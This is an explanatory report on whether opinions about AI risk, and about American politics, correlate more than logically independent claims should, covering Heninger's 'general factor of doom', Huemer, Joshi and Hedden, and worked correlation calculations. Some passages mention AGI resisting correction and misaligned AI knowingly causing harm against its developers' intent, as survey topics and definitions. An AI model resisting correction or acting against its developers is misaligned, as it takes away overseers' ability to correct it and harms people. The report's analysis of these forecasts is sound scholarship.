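# Suspicious correlation among logically independent beliefs about AI risk

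## The claim that opinions about AI risk hang together too well

People who think about the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree over many separate questions, such as how soon very capable systems will arrive, whether engineers can make them follow instructions, whether governments could regulate them, and who might abuse them. A person could in principle combine the answers in hundreds of ways. Some writers have the impression that most people in the debate hold one of a few combinations, so that one opinion is enough to predict the rest. They suspect that something other than evidence explains this pattern.

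One statement of the suspicion began with a surprising survey result about geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as artificially cooling the planet. In 2019 Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger published a survey of 723 climate negotiators and scientists from 153 countries (Future Earth, *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?*, 2019). Respondents who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in current mitigation efforts were more opposed to geoengineering than their less pessimistic colleagues. One might expect the opposite, since people who think mitigation is failing have more reason to consider an alternative. The researchers expected the opposite too, and Dannenberg recalls their surprise in *The future of geoengineering*, a post about the survey.

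### The general factor of doom

In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, written for AI Impacts, a group that also surveys AI researchers, Heninger (2022) guessed at an explanation for the result. Each expert may have started from an overall sense of how bad climate change would be and based their answers about damages, mitigation and geoengineering on that, rather than considering each question separately. Heninger called this overall pessimism a "general factor of doom" and linked it to p(doom), a person's probability that some catastrophe will happen. Heninger did not know where the pessimism comes from, but suggested it might come from one question the person had thought hard about, or from temperament. Heninger recommended answering the specific questions separately, combining the answers into several plausible futures, and only then working out a p(doom).

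The climate survey fits this guess less well than it first appears to. When Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger looked at the damage experts expected in their own countries, the relation reversed, and those who feared more damage at home were more open to geoengineering. General pessimism should have pushed both relations in the same direction. Support for geoengineering is also a policy preference rather than a forecast, and an expert may oppose it because it competes with cutting emissions, as one commenter on Heninger's post suggested. The puzzle is therefore more useful as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for it.

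Heninger then wondered whether the same thing happens among people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. The post lists nine questions, given here with the terms explained:

1. How long will it be until someone develops AGI? AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A person's answer to this question is that person's "timelines".
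2. How hard a takeoff will follow? Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and a hard takeoff is a fast one.
3. How fragile are good values? If two ethical systems differ slightly, are they about equally good, or might the small difference ruin everything?
4. How hard would people find it to give an AI a particular set of values?
5. How hard would it be to build a corrigible AGI, that is, one disposed to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off?
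6. Will simple failures of alignment come before catastrophic ones, and so give some warning?
7. How likely is human extinction if nobody solves the alignment problem?
8. How hard is it to design a good way of governing the research that makes AI more capable?
9. How hard is it to put such governance into practice and enforce it?

The pessimistic answers, in order, are "soon", "fast", "fragile", "hard", "hard", "no", "very likely", "hard" and "hard". Heninger had the impression that many people give roughly these answers or the opposite, optimistic ones.

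Heninger thought that some of these beliefs ought to be correlated, though people will differ over which. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, on Heninger's reading, thinks that short timelines and fast takeoff speeds tend to exclude each other. Someone else might group the questions under "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", and expect answers to correlate within each group but not between them. With so many arguments pointing in different directions, Heninger reasoned, it would be surprising if all the answers were correlated, and a general factor would then be the likely explanation. Commenters on Heninger's post at LessWrong, a forum that carries much of the writing on AI risk, replied that several of the questions are about the same underlying picture of AI. In a footnote, Heninger proposed an exercise in which the reader chooses "doomy" or "not doomy" at random for each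 question, then tries to write a plausible future that fits. If many of the 512 possible combinations make sensible stories, it is odd that people defend so few of them.

All this was an impression for which Heninger wrote "I don't have any good evidence", and the little data in the post does not change that. Heninger spot-checked three pairs of doom-related questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and the answers did not look correlated. Heninger set that result aside because the suspicion concerned AI safety researchers, a different and much smaller group. That is a fair reason, but the only survey data on AI in the post still points away from the claim. A graph then circulating on Twitter seemed to show a correlation between two doom-related questions, but its caption said it might contain "huge outrageous errors". Heninger asked for a proper survey of safety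 researchers with many more questions. Later work on why AI experts disagree includes *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025).

### A claim about where the opinions come from

A later version of the suspicion puts less weight on mood and more on social influence. In *aog's shortform*, the LessWrong user aog finds views on AGI "suspiciously correlated" and suggests that many people's views come more from social networks and popular writing than from independent reasoning. Unlike Heninger's explanation, in which a pessimist generalises from a gloomy disposition, this one depends on people picking up opinions from one another, and those opinions need not be gloomy. One of aog's examples is a group around the research organisation Epoch whose shared ideas include long timelines and optimism about alignment.

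Along with this complaint, aog's post praises Epoch for having its own intellectual culture. Most individuals cannot produce a useful worldview alone, aog writes, and new worldviews tend to develop in groups whose ideas make more sense together. As a remedy, aog wants more such groups, working from different assumptions, to find flaws in the existing groups' thinking.

One commenter objected that the claim "seems difficult to disprove" and asked what exactly it was. Another answered that disproof is easy, because people who had reasoned for themselves should be able to defend their views under scrutiny. But arguments spread through social networks just as conclusions do, so a person can absorb a belief together with a competent defence of it. Heninger had already noticed that the people in question "have detailed arguments" for their maximally or minimally doomy futures. A good defence is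 a reason to take a belief seriously, but it is weak evidence of how the speaker came to hold it. The objection therefore holds against aog's claim as worded. To test the claim, someone would have to say which opinions should *not* go together if people reasoned independently, and then check whether they do.

Heninger sketched a check of this kind for climate change, which involves asking experts how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with one degree of warming, how many people a 50-centimetre rise in sea level would displace, how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040, and how plants would grow if particles in the stratosphere scattered 2% of the sunlight. These subjects are all gloomy but have no obvious connection. If the same experts give the bleakest answer to every question, their answers seem more likely to reflect a general factor than four separate calculations.

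### What a correlation is

A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well people's answers to one question predict their answers to another. In this invented example, five people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

| Person | AGI will come soon | AGI will resist correction | Rules for AI will prove unenforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
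| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Chloe | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Eve | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The average in every column is 3. To find the correlation between the first two statements, take each person's distance from the average on both, multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Ana is 2 below average on the first statement and 1 below on the second, which gives (−2) × (−1) = 2. The five products are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, and their sum is 8. Then divide by the largest sum that the spread of the answers allows, which is 10 here. In symbols,

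r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 8/10 = 0.8,

where x and y are one person's two answers and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. People who expect AGI soon also tend to expect it to resist correction. Between the first statement and the third, the same sum gives exactly 0, so knowing someone's timelines is no help in guessing that person's view of regulation. Between the second and the third it gives −0.3, a slight tendency for the answers to run opposite ways. With only five people, chance alone could produce figures of this size, and a real survey needs far more.

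If there is a general factor of doom, all the correlations in such a table should be positive once the researcher has scored every question so that higher means gloomier. A single high correlation would not be enough, since three questions make three pairs and Heninger's nine make 36.

Correlation is also different from agreement. If all five people had answered 5 to every question, they would agree completely, but we couldn't calculate a correlation because nobody would differ from the average. The suspicion about AI risk concerns how people differ, namely that those who disagree on one question split into the same groups on the others.

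Psychologists often explain correlations like this by a hidden trait. *The structure of mass political belief systems* gives the example of belief in conspiracy theories, which is commonly explained by differences in people's general "conspiracy mentality". The paper argues that this kind of explanation is too simple for the left–right spectrum in politics. Heninger's general factor is an explanation of the same type, and it could also be too simple, because answers about AI doom can correlate without a single cause behind them all.

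### Claims, minds and populations

Much confusion in this debate comes from saying that beliefs "go together" without saying where.

Claims can bear on one another regardless of who believes them. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) gives the example of a government budget. Nobody can consistently hold that the government should spend more and collect less while improving its balance. People may fail to notice such a link. Converse reports that American adults who favoured more welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. Two claims are logically independent when evidence about one gives no reason to accept or reject the other. The next section makes this definition exact.

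Beliefs can also fit together in one person's mind, but that doesn't prove the claims are connected. Converse describes visitors to the Shakers, an American religious community that practised celibacy, plain dress and withdrawal from the world. The Shakers prized technological progress, and their inventions included a prototype of the washing machine. But visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to abhor such progress, because withdrawal from the world seemed to imply distrust of machines.

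In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare their own worldview, in which AI will change society gradually as other powerful technologies have, with one in which superintelligence is near. They call each a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary and predictions, and warn that anyone who mixes the two risks inconsistency. Yet they also write that their arguments about the economy and their arguments about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other.

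Finally, answers can correlate across a population, which is all that an ordinary one-off survey measures. Interviewed by Grossmann (2022) in *How we connect our political beliefs*, the psychologist Mark Brandt says that attitudes may occur together because people see them as connected or for a variety of other reasons. Brandt asks participants directly about the connections they see. For every pair from a list of ten or eleven attitudes, they rate how likely someone who holds one is to hold the other. The connections that individuals see do not always match the ones in the population. Brandt and Morgan (2021) warn in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems* that one-off surveys blend differences between people with variation within each person, and that this blending cannot be seen in the data.

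A high correlation between, say, views on timelines and views on regulation would therefore not show that any respondent thinks one supports the other, or that one actually does. Heninger and aog both suspect that the answers correlate strongly even though the claims bear on each other weakly or not at all. Establishing this takes a survey to measure the correlation and an argument, for each pair of claims, about how much they bear on each other.

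### Dividing effort among dangers

The question has a practical side, because people who want to reduce AI risk must choose which danger to work on. Misalignment is danger from the AI system's own aims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines it as the system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developer. The paper defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing the system to do harm that the developer did not want, such as attacking critical infrastructure. Power concentration is the danger that a few people gain control over everyone else through AI. It needs its own name because that definition of misuse excludes a developer who uses an obedient system to seize power, since the harm is what the developer intended.

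Work on one of these dangers can make another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) count a seizure of power as misuse and point out that a would-be dictator needs an AGI that is at least partly aligned, since one that ignores instructions would be no use for the plan. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid this. They consider both misalignment and misuse severe dangers.

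Anyone dividing money or careers among AI risks needs to know how the risks compare, which a general factor of doom cannot show. Suppose a funder puts misalignment at 10%, misuse at 5% and power concentration at 5%, then doubles all three after a year of alarming news. The funder now has more reason to spend on AI risk, but no reason to divide the money differently, even if all the news was about misuse.

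The same holds for choices within a single line of work. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour safety measures that developers can adopt quickly. They also find it plausible that AI systems doing research will speed up progress in a runaway loop. But they assume that capabilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort behind them, which lets them test their methods step by step as systems improve. A reader who inferred sudden leaps from short timelines, merely because the same people usually hold both opinions, would give up on that testing without looking at any evidence about leaps.

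## The argument from clustered opinions to error

Political philosophy has an older and more exact version of the suspicion that Heninger and aog voiced about AI, with examples from American politics. A person's view on abortion helps predict their view on gun control, though the two subjects have little in common. The legal scholar Dan Kahan makes the point with factual questions, in a passage that the economics website Econlib (2016) reprints. His examples are whether concealed handguns raise or lower the murder rate and whether deep underground storage of nuclear waste is safe. Evidence about one has no bearing on the other, so Kahan sees "no logical reason" for people's positions on them to cluster.

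Two philosophers built an argument on this kind of observation. Huemer (2016), in *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, uses it to support the thesis in the title. Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, concludes more mildly that partisans have either let irrelevant influences shape their beliefs or seen only a biased part of the evidence, which they may have weighed quite rationally. Their shared reasoning goes roughly like this:

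1. On many political questions, people's answers fall into two opposed clusters.
2. The questions are logically independent of one another.
3. If one cluster has the right answer to most of the disputed questions, the other has the wrong answer to most of them.
4. The members of that other cluster are then anti-reliable on those questions, meaning that they are wrong more often than a coin toss would be.
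5. No plausible way of forming beliefs makes a large group anti-reliable across many independent questions.
6. So probably neither cluster is right about most of the disputed questions, and something other than skill at finding the truth explains the clusters.

Joshi goes on to advise people who hold a whole package to moderate their views.

The argument applies when one large group accepts every belief on a list of unrelated beliefs and a second large group rejects them all. Disagreement alone is not enough, since people who believe that the earth is round need not doubt it because some others think it flat. Holding many unrelated beliefs at once is also normal. Traldi (2024), in *Political Beliefs*, lists three of his own: that it is dark outside, that Paris is the capital of France, and that two and two make four.

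### When two claims are independent

Huemer and Joshi define independence differently, and Hedden's *The Rational Partisan*, a reply to both, criticises each definition. For Joshi, two issues are independent if a position on one does not commit a person to any position on the other. Hedden objects that issues can be related without this kind of commitment. Someone who favours publicly funded health care has some reason to favour publicly funded education too, but can oppose it without contradiction. Joshi's test would count these two issues as independent, but they plainly aren't, or at least not to the same degree as abortion and the minimum wage.

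Huemer instead defines two beliefs as logically unrelated if neither, if true, would be evidence for or against the other. But clustering can itself create such evidence. Suppose an observer knows that opinions on abortion and guns come in two packages, and thinks there is a fair chance that one package is entirely right. If the observer learns that liberals are right about abortion, the liberal view on guns becomes more probable too. The two beliefs are now related by Huemer's definition, although nothing about abortion bears on guns and the connection depends entirely on who believes what.

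Hedden's repair is to leave such facts out. First-order evidence bears directly on a question, as a study of what an abortion ban would do bears on whether to have one. Higher-order evidence concerns who holds which beliefs. Two claims A and B are independent if, given only the first-order evidence E,

P(A | B, E) = P(A | E).

In words, if the direct evidence makes A 60% likely, then A stays at 60% on the supposition that B is true.

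Hedden cautions that the definition needs a sharp line between the two kinds of evidence, and in other work with Kevin Dorst he has argued that no such line exists. This caveat is strongest when few people can inspect the direct evidence themselves. A reader who cannot follow the technical arguments about AI may have little evidence except what experts think, and the same experts have opinions on many questions.

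Few pairs of real claims will satisfy the equation exactly. The argument still works as long as the connection between the claims is much too weak to explain the correlation between people's answers.

### Nine opinions and one axis

Joshi's figures come from a survey by Simon Cullen of 406 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays volunteers for small online tasks. They rated their agreement with nine claims on a five-point scale:

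- Abortion is morally wrong in most circumstances.
- Taxing carbon emissions to reduce global warming is a good idea.
- Illegal immigration into the United States is a serious problem.
- Homosexual couples should be permitted to marry.
- The federal minimum wage should rise.
- The government should tighten controls on gun ownership.
- Preferences for racial minorities in college admissions are not justified.
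- The police unfairly target African Americans.
- American businesses face too many regulations.

The correlations that Joshi reports include these:

| Pair of claims | r |
|---|---|
| Abortion is wrong; homosexual couples should be permitted to marry | −0.544 |
| The minimum wage should rise; the police target African Americans | 0.441 |
| Illegal immigration is a serious problem; gun controls should tighten | −0.385 |
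| A carbon tax is a good idea; homosexual couples should be permitted to marry | 0.381 |

For comparison, Joshi notes that height and weight correlate at about 0.4 among male college students.

Cullen's data were also put through a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variation between people. Only one component was worth keeping. It explained 44.2% of the variation, and Joshi reads it as the familiar left–right axis. If the nine answers had been unrelated, each component would have explained about a ninth of the variation, or 11%. The first component would explain 44.2% if all 36 pairs of claims correlated at about 0.37, so the four pairs in the table are not outliers.

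A single axis doesn't necessarily mean two clusters, because people could be spread along it with most of them near the middle. Under Hedden's definition, a package of opinions still counts as a cluster if more people hold it than hold any *particular* mixture, even if most people hold some mixture. Correlations like Cullen's tend to produce clusters in that sense. They don't show a country divided into two camps, and more than half of the variation in the answers lies off the main axis.

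The participants were also paid volunteers rather than a representative sample, and some may have answered to support their political side instead of reporting their beliefs. Cullen tried to limit this by asking about political identity only near the end. Joshi discusses a more substantial complication from Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, who found that in the American population as a whole, opinions on race and economics go together while opinions on religious matters such as abortion form a largely separate group. A single axis fitted well only among white Americans in the top fifth for human capital, roughly education and skill. Joshi replies that two axes would not remove the puzzle, since immigration, the minimum wage and affirmative action all lie on the same axis and still look independent.

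### People who are reliably wrong

To explain why a second cluster matters, Joshi imagines giving the general public a hard physics quiz on unrelated topics, from solid-state physics to general relativity. The physicists' answers would cluster around the correct ones. Everyone else would guess, so their answers would be scattered. Physicists can dismiss the disagreement because they know the subject and the others don't.

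Now suppose that the quiz has nine yes-or-no questions and that a large group gives the opposite of the physicists' answer to every one. Ignorance cannot explain this, because a person who guesses gets about half the answers right and will miss all nine only once in 512 attempts. If people regularly miss all nine, something must be steering them away from the truth in every branch of physics. Huemer makes the same point about politics. Some people may be generally good at finding the truth, which could produce one cluster of true but unrelated beliefs. But the beliefs of people who are bad at it "should be, at worst, unrelated to the truth".

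There is an exception that matters for AI. One mistake can make a person wrong on many questions if the answers all depend on it. Joshi's example is an engineer who designs a moon lander believing that gravity there is 2.62 metres per second squared, when it is 1.62. Every trajectory calculation will be wrong. Likewise, if libertarianism is false, a convinced libertarian will give wrong answers about public spending on health care, unemployment insurance and housing. The underlying mistake explains why such people are anti-reliable, but the questions they get wrong are not independent. Heninger's commenters were relying on this exception when they said that several of the nine doom questions concern a single picture of AI. If they are right, a mistake in that picture would make someone wrong about all of those questions.

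The exception removes the special problem only if all the issues rest on one principle, in which case only ordinary disagreement remains. If nine issues rest on five separate principles, a partisan must still explain why the other side is wrong about all five.

Joshi looks for a general failing that could make one side anti-reliable and does not find a convincing one. Low intelligence would lead to guessing rather than consistent error, and the research Joshi cites links greater cognitive ability with more liberal social views and more conservative economic ones. A general distrust of experts would be a better explanation, because a person who rejects good sources can end up wrong on many subjects. But Joshi argues that neither party distrusts experts in general. Conservatives are more sceptical about climate science, but on economic policy they are often closer to economists than people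 on the left are. Biased reasoning seems about equally common on both sides.

The candidate Joshi finds most promising comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that liberals respond mainly to concerns about care and fairness, while conservatives also respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that the three extra concerns distort people's judgement, and a conservative could say that liberals are blind to part of morality. Joshi suspects that the questionnaire is biased towards this finding, since one item tests for a sense of sanctity by asking about chastity, which social conservatives already value. Liberals might have a similar sense of sanctity about the natural environment.

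Joshi also admits that anti-reliable groups may exist. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, the public systematically disagrees with economists about trade, profits and employment. Joshi claims only that anyone who accuses a large group of consistent error on unrelated questions must explain how that error arose.

Hedden rejects even the step from error to anti-reliability. Liberals and conservatives agree about many political matters, such as that slavery should be illegal, but people overlook these because nobody argues about them. A side that is wrong on every disputed question may therefore be right about most things. This does little to weaken Joshi's argument, which concerns only questions on which the parties disagree. Hedden's stronger point is that people can be wrong about all the disputed questions through bad luck, without any tendency to be wrong. If thousands of people adopt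 all their opinions from one leader, they will share all the leader's mistakes, even if the leader is right more often than not. Hedden develops this into a model in which one cluster consists of independent thinkers who have found the truth. But this reply defends the mistaken side against the charge of anti-reliability by supposing that its members copied their opinions, which is what Huemer and Joshi suspected.

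### How much correlation skill can produce

Huemer allows that differences in skill could make true but unrelated beliefs correlate. Neither he nor Joshi calculates how strong that effect could be. The derivation below is this report's own.

A person's competence c is the probability of correctly answering each of two independent yes-or-no questions. Suppose that c is the same for both questions but varies from person to person, with mean m. Suppose also that, among people of equal competence, a mistake on one question makes a mistake on the other neither more nor less likely. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

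A randomly chosen person is right on either question with probability m, so each score has variance m(1 − m). Someone with competence c gets both questions right with probability c². The share of the population that gets both right is therefore the average of c², and the covariance of the two scores is that average minus m², which is by definition the variance of c. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a score gives the correlation:

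r = Var(c) / (m(1 − m)).

A pollster who doesn't know the right answers can still use the formula, because scoring "yes" answers as 1, instead of right answers, may change the sign of the correlation but not its size.

Now add the condition that nobody is worse than chance, so that c lies between ½ and 1. For a given mean, c varies most when everyone is at one end or the other, with some people who know every answer and others who only guess. In that case Var(c) = (m − ½)(1 − m), and so

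r ≤ (m − ½) / m = 1 − 1/(2m).

Joshi's physics quiz is exactly this extreme case. Suppose that 100 physicists and 100 guessers answer two questions. All the physicists get both right. Of the guessers, 25 get both right, 25 get both wrong and 50 get one of each. Altogether 125 of the 200 people have two right answers, and 75% are right on each question. The correlation is (0.625 − 0.75²) / (0.75 × 0.25), which is one third. With fewer physicists it falls quickly:

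| Average competence m | Who takes the quiz | Largest possible r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | half know, half guess | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | a fifth know, four fifths guess | 1/6 |
| 0.5 | everyone guesses | 0 |

The average competence, m, is also the share of people who give the right answer. If the public divides evenly on a question, m is ½, and since nobody's competence is below ½, everyone's must be exactly ½. Everyone is then guessing, so differences in skill can't produce a correlation. An even split on one of the two questions is enough for this, whatever people's competence on the other.

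So when a question splits the public evenly and the answers still correlate clearly with those to another question, differences in skill cannot explain the correlation unless some people are anti-reliable, meaning they are wrong more often than right. If half the population were right 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the correlation would be 0.09/0.25, or 0.36, which is about the size of the correlations in Cullen's survey. Anyone who finds such a population hard to believe in needs another explanation, such as people copying one another, relying on the same sources or reasoning from a shared premise.

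The formula applies most directly to surveys with yes-or-no answers. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) tabulates correlations of this type from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults. In 2019, views on abortion correlated at 0.37 with views on whether the government should regulate the economy. For skill alone to produce that figure, at least 79% of people would have to be right on both questions. Views on racial discrimination correlated at 0.49 with views on government help for the poor. That would require at least 98% to be right on both, which would leave little dispute over either question.

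The assumption that people do better than chance matters less than the assumption that their errors are independent. Published evidence might mislead everyone who studies a question, so that careful readers do worse than guessers. The majority would then be wrong, but an even split would still rule out a correlation, as long as everyone did better than chance or everyone did worse. Copying and shared premises both violate the independence of errors, so a correlation above the bound can't be used to distinguish between them. The formula also assumes that each question has a right answer. Some philosophers have doubted this about moral claims, but the doubt doesn't apply to forecasts about AI, since AGI either will or will not arrive by a given year.

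Survey scales fit this argument only roughly, because "agree slightly" is neither right nor wrong and some people tick "agree" for everything. Reducing a scale to yes or no usually lowers the correlation. If the underlying opinions follow bell curves and each question splits respondents evenly, a correlation of 0.44 on a fine scale becomes about 0.29. Careless answers also lower correlations, since two noisy measures will correlate only weakly even if what they measure is connected (Econlib 2015, a post on political opinion). A low correlation between two single survey items is therefore poor evidence that the underlying opinions are unconnected.

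### Whether deep values unite each side

This assumes that the political questions are independent, and many writers believe they are not. A 2023 Econlib review of Randall Holcombe's book *Following Their Leaders* lists several theories of what holds each side together. The economist Thomas Sowell attributes it to a vision of human nature. People with a "constrained" vision think human selfishness is permanent and laws must contain it, while people with an "unconstrained" vision think better institutions could bring out human goodness. The linguist George Lakoff traces the division to ideals of family life, with a strict father on one side and a nurturing parent on the other. If a theory like this is correct, each party may be making one large mistake or none, as in the case of the moon lander.

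Joshi tests the idea on the Priority View, a moral theory on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone who accepts this view could still oppose a higher minimum wage, affirmative action and more lenient treatment of illegal immigrants, though the view might seem to explain why liberals favour all three. Minimum wages may destroy the jobs of unskilled workers, and some researchers argue that affirmative action harms the students it is supposed to help. If the number of immigrants must be limited, the view could favour people from Ethiopia over people from Mexico, because the poorest people in the world are more likely to be in Ethiopia. Joshi doesn't endorse these arguments, but uses them to show that the principle can't settle any of these issues without facts, and the facts about wages are separate from the facts about college admissions.

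Other proposed principles cover only part of the list. Hedden observes that belief in small government is hard to reconcile with a ban on abortion. Conservatives who oppose abortion could also say that they are the ones standing up for the little guy. Religion better explains views on abortion and same-sex marriage. Joshi concedes that these two issues may not be independent, and they have the strongest correlation of any pair in Cullen's data. But religion has no obvious connection to views on a carbon tax.

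This defence of independence proves less than Joshi needs. It shows only that a believer in the Priority View can consistently take either side on the minimum wage. By that standard, views on health care and education are independent too, which was Hedden's complaint about the definition. But given the evidence people have, a principle may still make one answer more likely than another, and that would be enough to connect several issues. Traldi similarly objects that Joshi shows how people *could* hold the same values but support different policies, when the question is what actually causes partisans to disagree. Traldi adds that their disagreements might stem from a common factual dispute instead of a moral one, for example about how people respond to incentives or whether they can be trusted. Joshi says little about this possibility, which is close to Sowell's theory.

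A similar problem affects *The Myth of Left and Right*, in which Hyrum and Verlan Lewis argue that no essence unites either side. They do accept narrower principles, such as support for economic freedom. Caplan, in a post that shares the book's title, asks whether their arguments about logical independence would also rule out those principles. The question is fair because, given suitable assumptions about the facts, a person can consistently support one of almost any two policies and oppose the other. That possibility alone cannot show that the policies are unrelated.

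A better test is how strong a uniting value would have to be. If one value is the only connection between two opinions, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their separate correlations with the value. To explain the correlation of 0.44 between opinions on the minimum wage and policing, a value would have to correlate at about 0.66 with each. In Cullen's survey, where respondents placed themselves from left to right correlated with their nine answers at only 0.48 to 0.58. A single question measures a worldview imprecisely, and a good questionnaire about human nature might do better. But it would have to predict opinions on wages and policing better than respondents' own political label does.

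Changes over time are harder to explain with a fixed vision. In the surveys that Bonomi tabulates, the correlation between views on abortion and on regulating the economy rose from 0.05 in 2004 to 0.37 in 2019. The correlation between views on immigration and on company profits went from −0.13 to 0.27 over the same period, so people who leaned left on one had been slightly more likely to lean right on the other, but became more likely to lean left on both. The logical relations between these subjects can hardly have changed in fifteen years. Defenders of visions could answer that the policies under debate changed, or that people gradually worked out what their values implied. The second answer does not easily explain the change of sign, and it implies that for years most Americans missed connections that supposedly form the core of their politics.

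Parties have also reversed their positions without losing many supporters. Huemer, in the later *Ideology Isn't About Ideas (2)*, recalls that Republicans were hostile to Russia until 2016 and then quickly warmed to it. Holcombe's explanation is that people anchor on a party or leader and adopt whatever positions come with it. The Lewises say much the same, and a defence of their theory from Heterodox Academy adds that people afterwards invent a story about how all the positions come from one idea. If so, a partisan's sincere talk of equality or freedom is weak evidence that either value led them to those positions.

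Some Republicans did leave, including the columnist George Will. Huemer thinks that commentators and party leaders tend to believe their ideology, while for most voters it is closer to a show of loyalty. The Econlib review likewise suggests that theories about visions describe careful thinkers better than they describe other people. People who write at length about AI risk are more like columnists than like average voters, so a shared premise is a more plausible alternative to copying as an explanation for their clustered opinions than for those of the American public.

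## The reply that independent thinkers cluster around the truth

Hedden replies to Huemer and Joshi without assuming that a shared premise unites the beliefs on each side. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the disputed political questions are independent, and accepts that most clusters may come from people following one another. He still concludes that people who find themselves in a cluster should become *more* confident that they are right about everything. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophy, lists his paper as forthcoming in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, and no published reply to it seems to have appeared. Hedden himself concedes some of the objections below. The calculations with nine AI questions, and the objections that rest on them, are this report's own.

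### Thinkers, leaders and followers

The model is related to the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. Suppose that voters choose between two options, that each has the same probability, above one half, of picking the right one, and that their mistakes are independent. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises and approaches certainty. Condorcet's theorem concerns a single question, whereas Hedden considers a list of questions and asks which combinations of answers will be popular.

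His imaginary population answers a list of independent yes-or-no questions under these rules:

1. Everyone who thinks independently has the same competence p, somewhat above one half, on every question.
2. One thinker's success on a question has no bearing on anyone else's success, or on the same thinker's success on other questions.
3. Chance picks some of these thinkers as potential opinion leaders.
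4. Everyone else has some probability of becoming a follower, who chooses one leader at random and copies all of that leader's answers.

Leave the followers aside for a moment. An independent thinker resembles someone who tosses a coin once per question, with heads for a right answer and a bias towards heads. The probability of one particular combination with k right answers out of n is

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

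Turning one wrong answer into a right one multiplies a combination's probability by p/(1 − p), which is more than 1, so the all-true combination is more probable than any other. It may still be improbable. With a competence of 0.6 and ten questions, one person gets everything right with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But in a large enough population of independent thinkers, the all-true combination will be the most common.

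Followers also form clusters, wherever their leaders' answers fall. If there are five clusters, Hedden infers that four each consist of one leader's followers and that the fifth surrounds the truth.

Nobody in this story is anti-reliable, and followers who are wrong together about many questions have just been unlucky. Each leader has a competence of 0.6, meaning a 60% chance of being right on each question, and so does anyone who copies a leader chosen without regard to the truth. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, derives the same result for voters who follow an equally competent leader with probability π and otherwise judge for themselves. Their competence stays at p whatever π is, while the correlation between any two voters rises to π². If they follow half the time, each is still right 60% of the time, but their votes correlate at 0.25.

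This is an advantage over any account that depends on some people being reliably wrong. Piovarchy (2023) argues in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company* that such people are extremely rare, and notes that one would be very valuable. Someone who was always wrong about whether a share price would rise or fall would be as useful to an investor as someone who was always right.

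Hedden's result also holds when most of the model's assumptions are relaxed. Questions can have six possible answers instead of two, as long as people are more likely to give the right answer than any other. Competence can vary, as long as it stays above one half. Followers can outnumber thinkers, and groupthink could replace opinion leaders. Following isn't foolish in the model either, since followers are right as often as everyone else, and it would be the better policy if leaders knew more than other people. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) similarly defends real partisans, arguing that people who cannot assess a health policy themselves may sensibly trust experts who share their values, because those experts are trying to bring about the outcomes these people want.

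### Nine questions about AI

Take Heninger's nine questions about AI doom, and suppose that each has a right answer, "doomy" or "not doomy", which nobody knows for certain. If 1,000 independent thinkers with a competence of 0.6 answer them, the expected numbers are these:

| Right answers | Different combinations | People holding each one | People altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10.1 | 10 |
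| 8 | 9 | 6.7 | 60 |
| 7 | 36 | 4.5 | 161 |
| 6 | 84 | 3.0 | 251 |
| 5 | 126 | 2.0 | 251 |
| 4 or fewer | 256 | 1.3 or fewer | 267 |

Most people get between four and seven answers right, but they are spread over so many combinations that only about two people hold any given set with five right answers, while about ten hold the all-true set. Those ten, and the people whose answers differ only slightly from theirs, are the truth cluster.

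If fifty followers of a leader who has five right answers join the group, more than fifty people will hold that leader's combination, about five times as many as hold the true one, so anyone looking for clusters will notice the followers first. Hedden accepts that the truth cluster may be small and obscure, and he does not claim that either main American party is right about everything.

With 1,000 thinkers, the truth cluster may not stand out even among the independent thinkers. An average of ten people hold the all-true set, but nearly seven hold each of the nine combinations with a single mistake, so one of those combinations can easily have more holders by chance. The all-true set will be the single most common combination in only about three such populations out of ten. With 10,000 thinkers, it would be the most common more than nine times out of ten. Hedden stipulates a suitably large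 population, but a specialist field may not contain 10,000 people who have independently thought through all nine questions. Counting everyone within one answer of a given set helps somewhat, since about 70 people are that close to the truth and only about 21 are that close to a typical set with five right.

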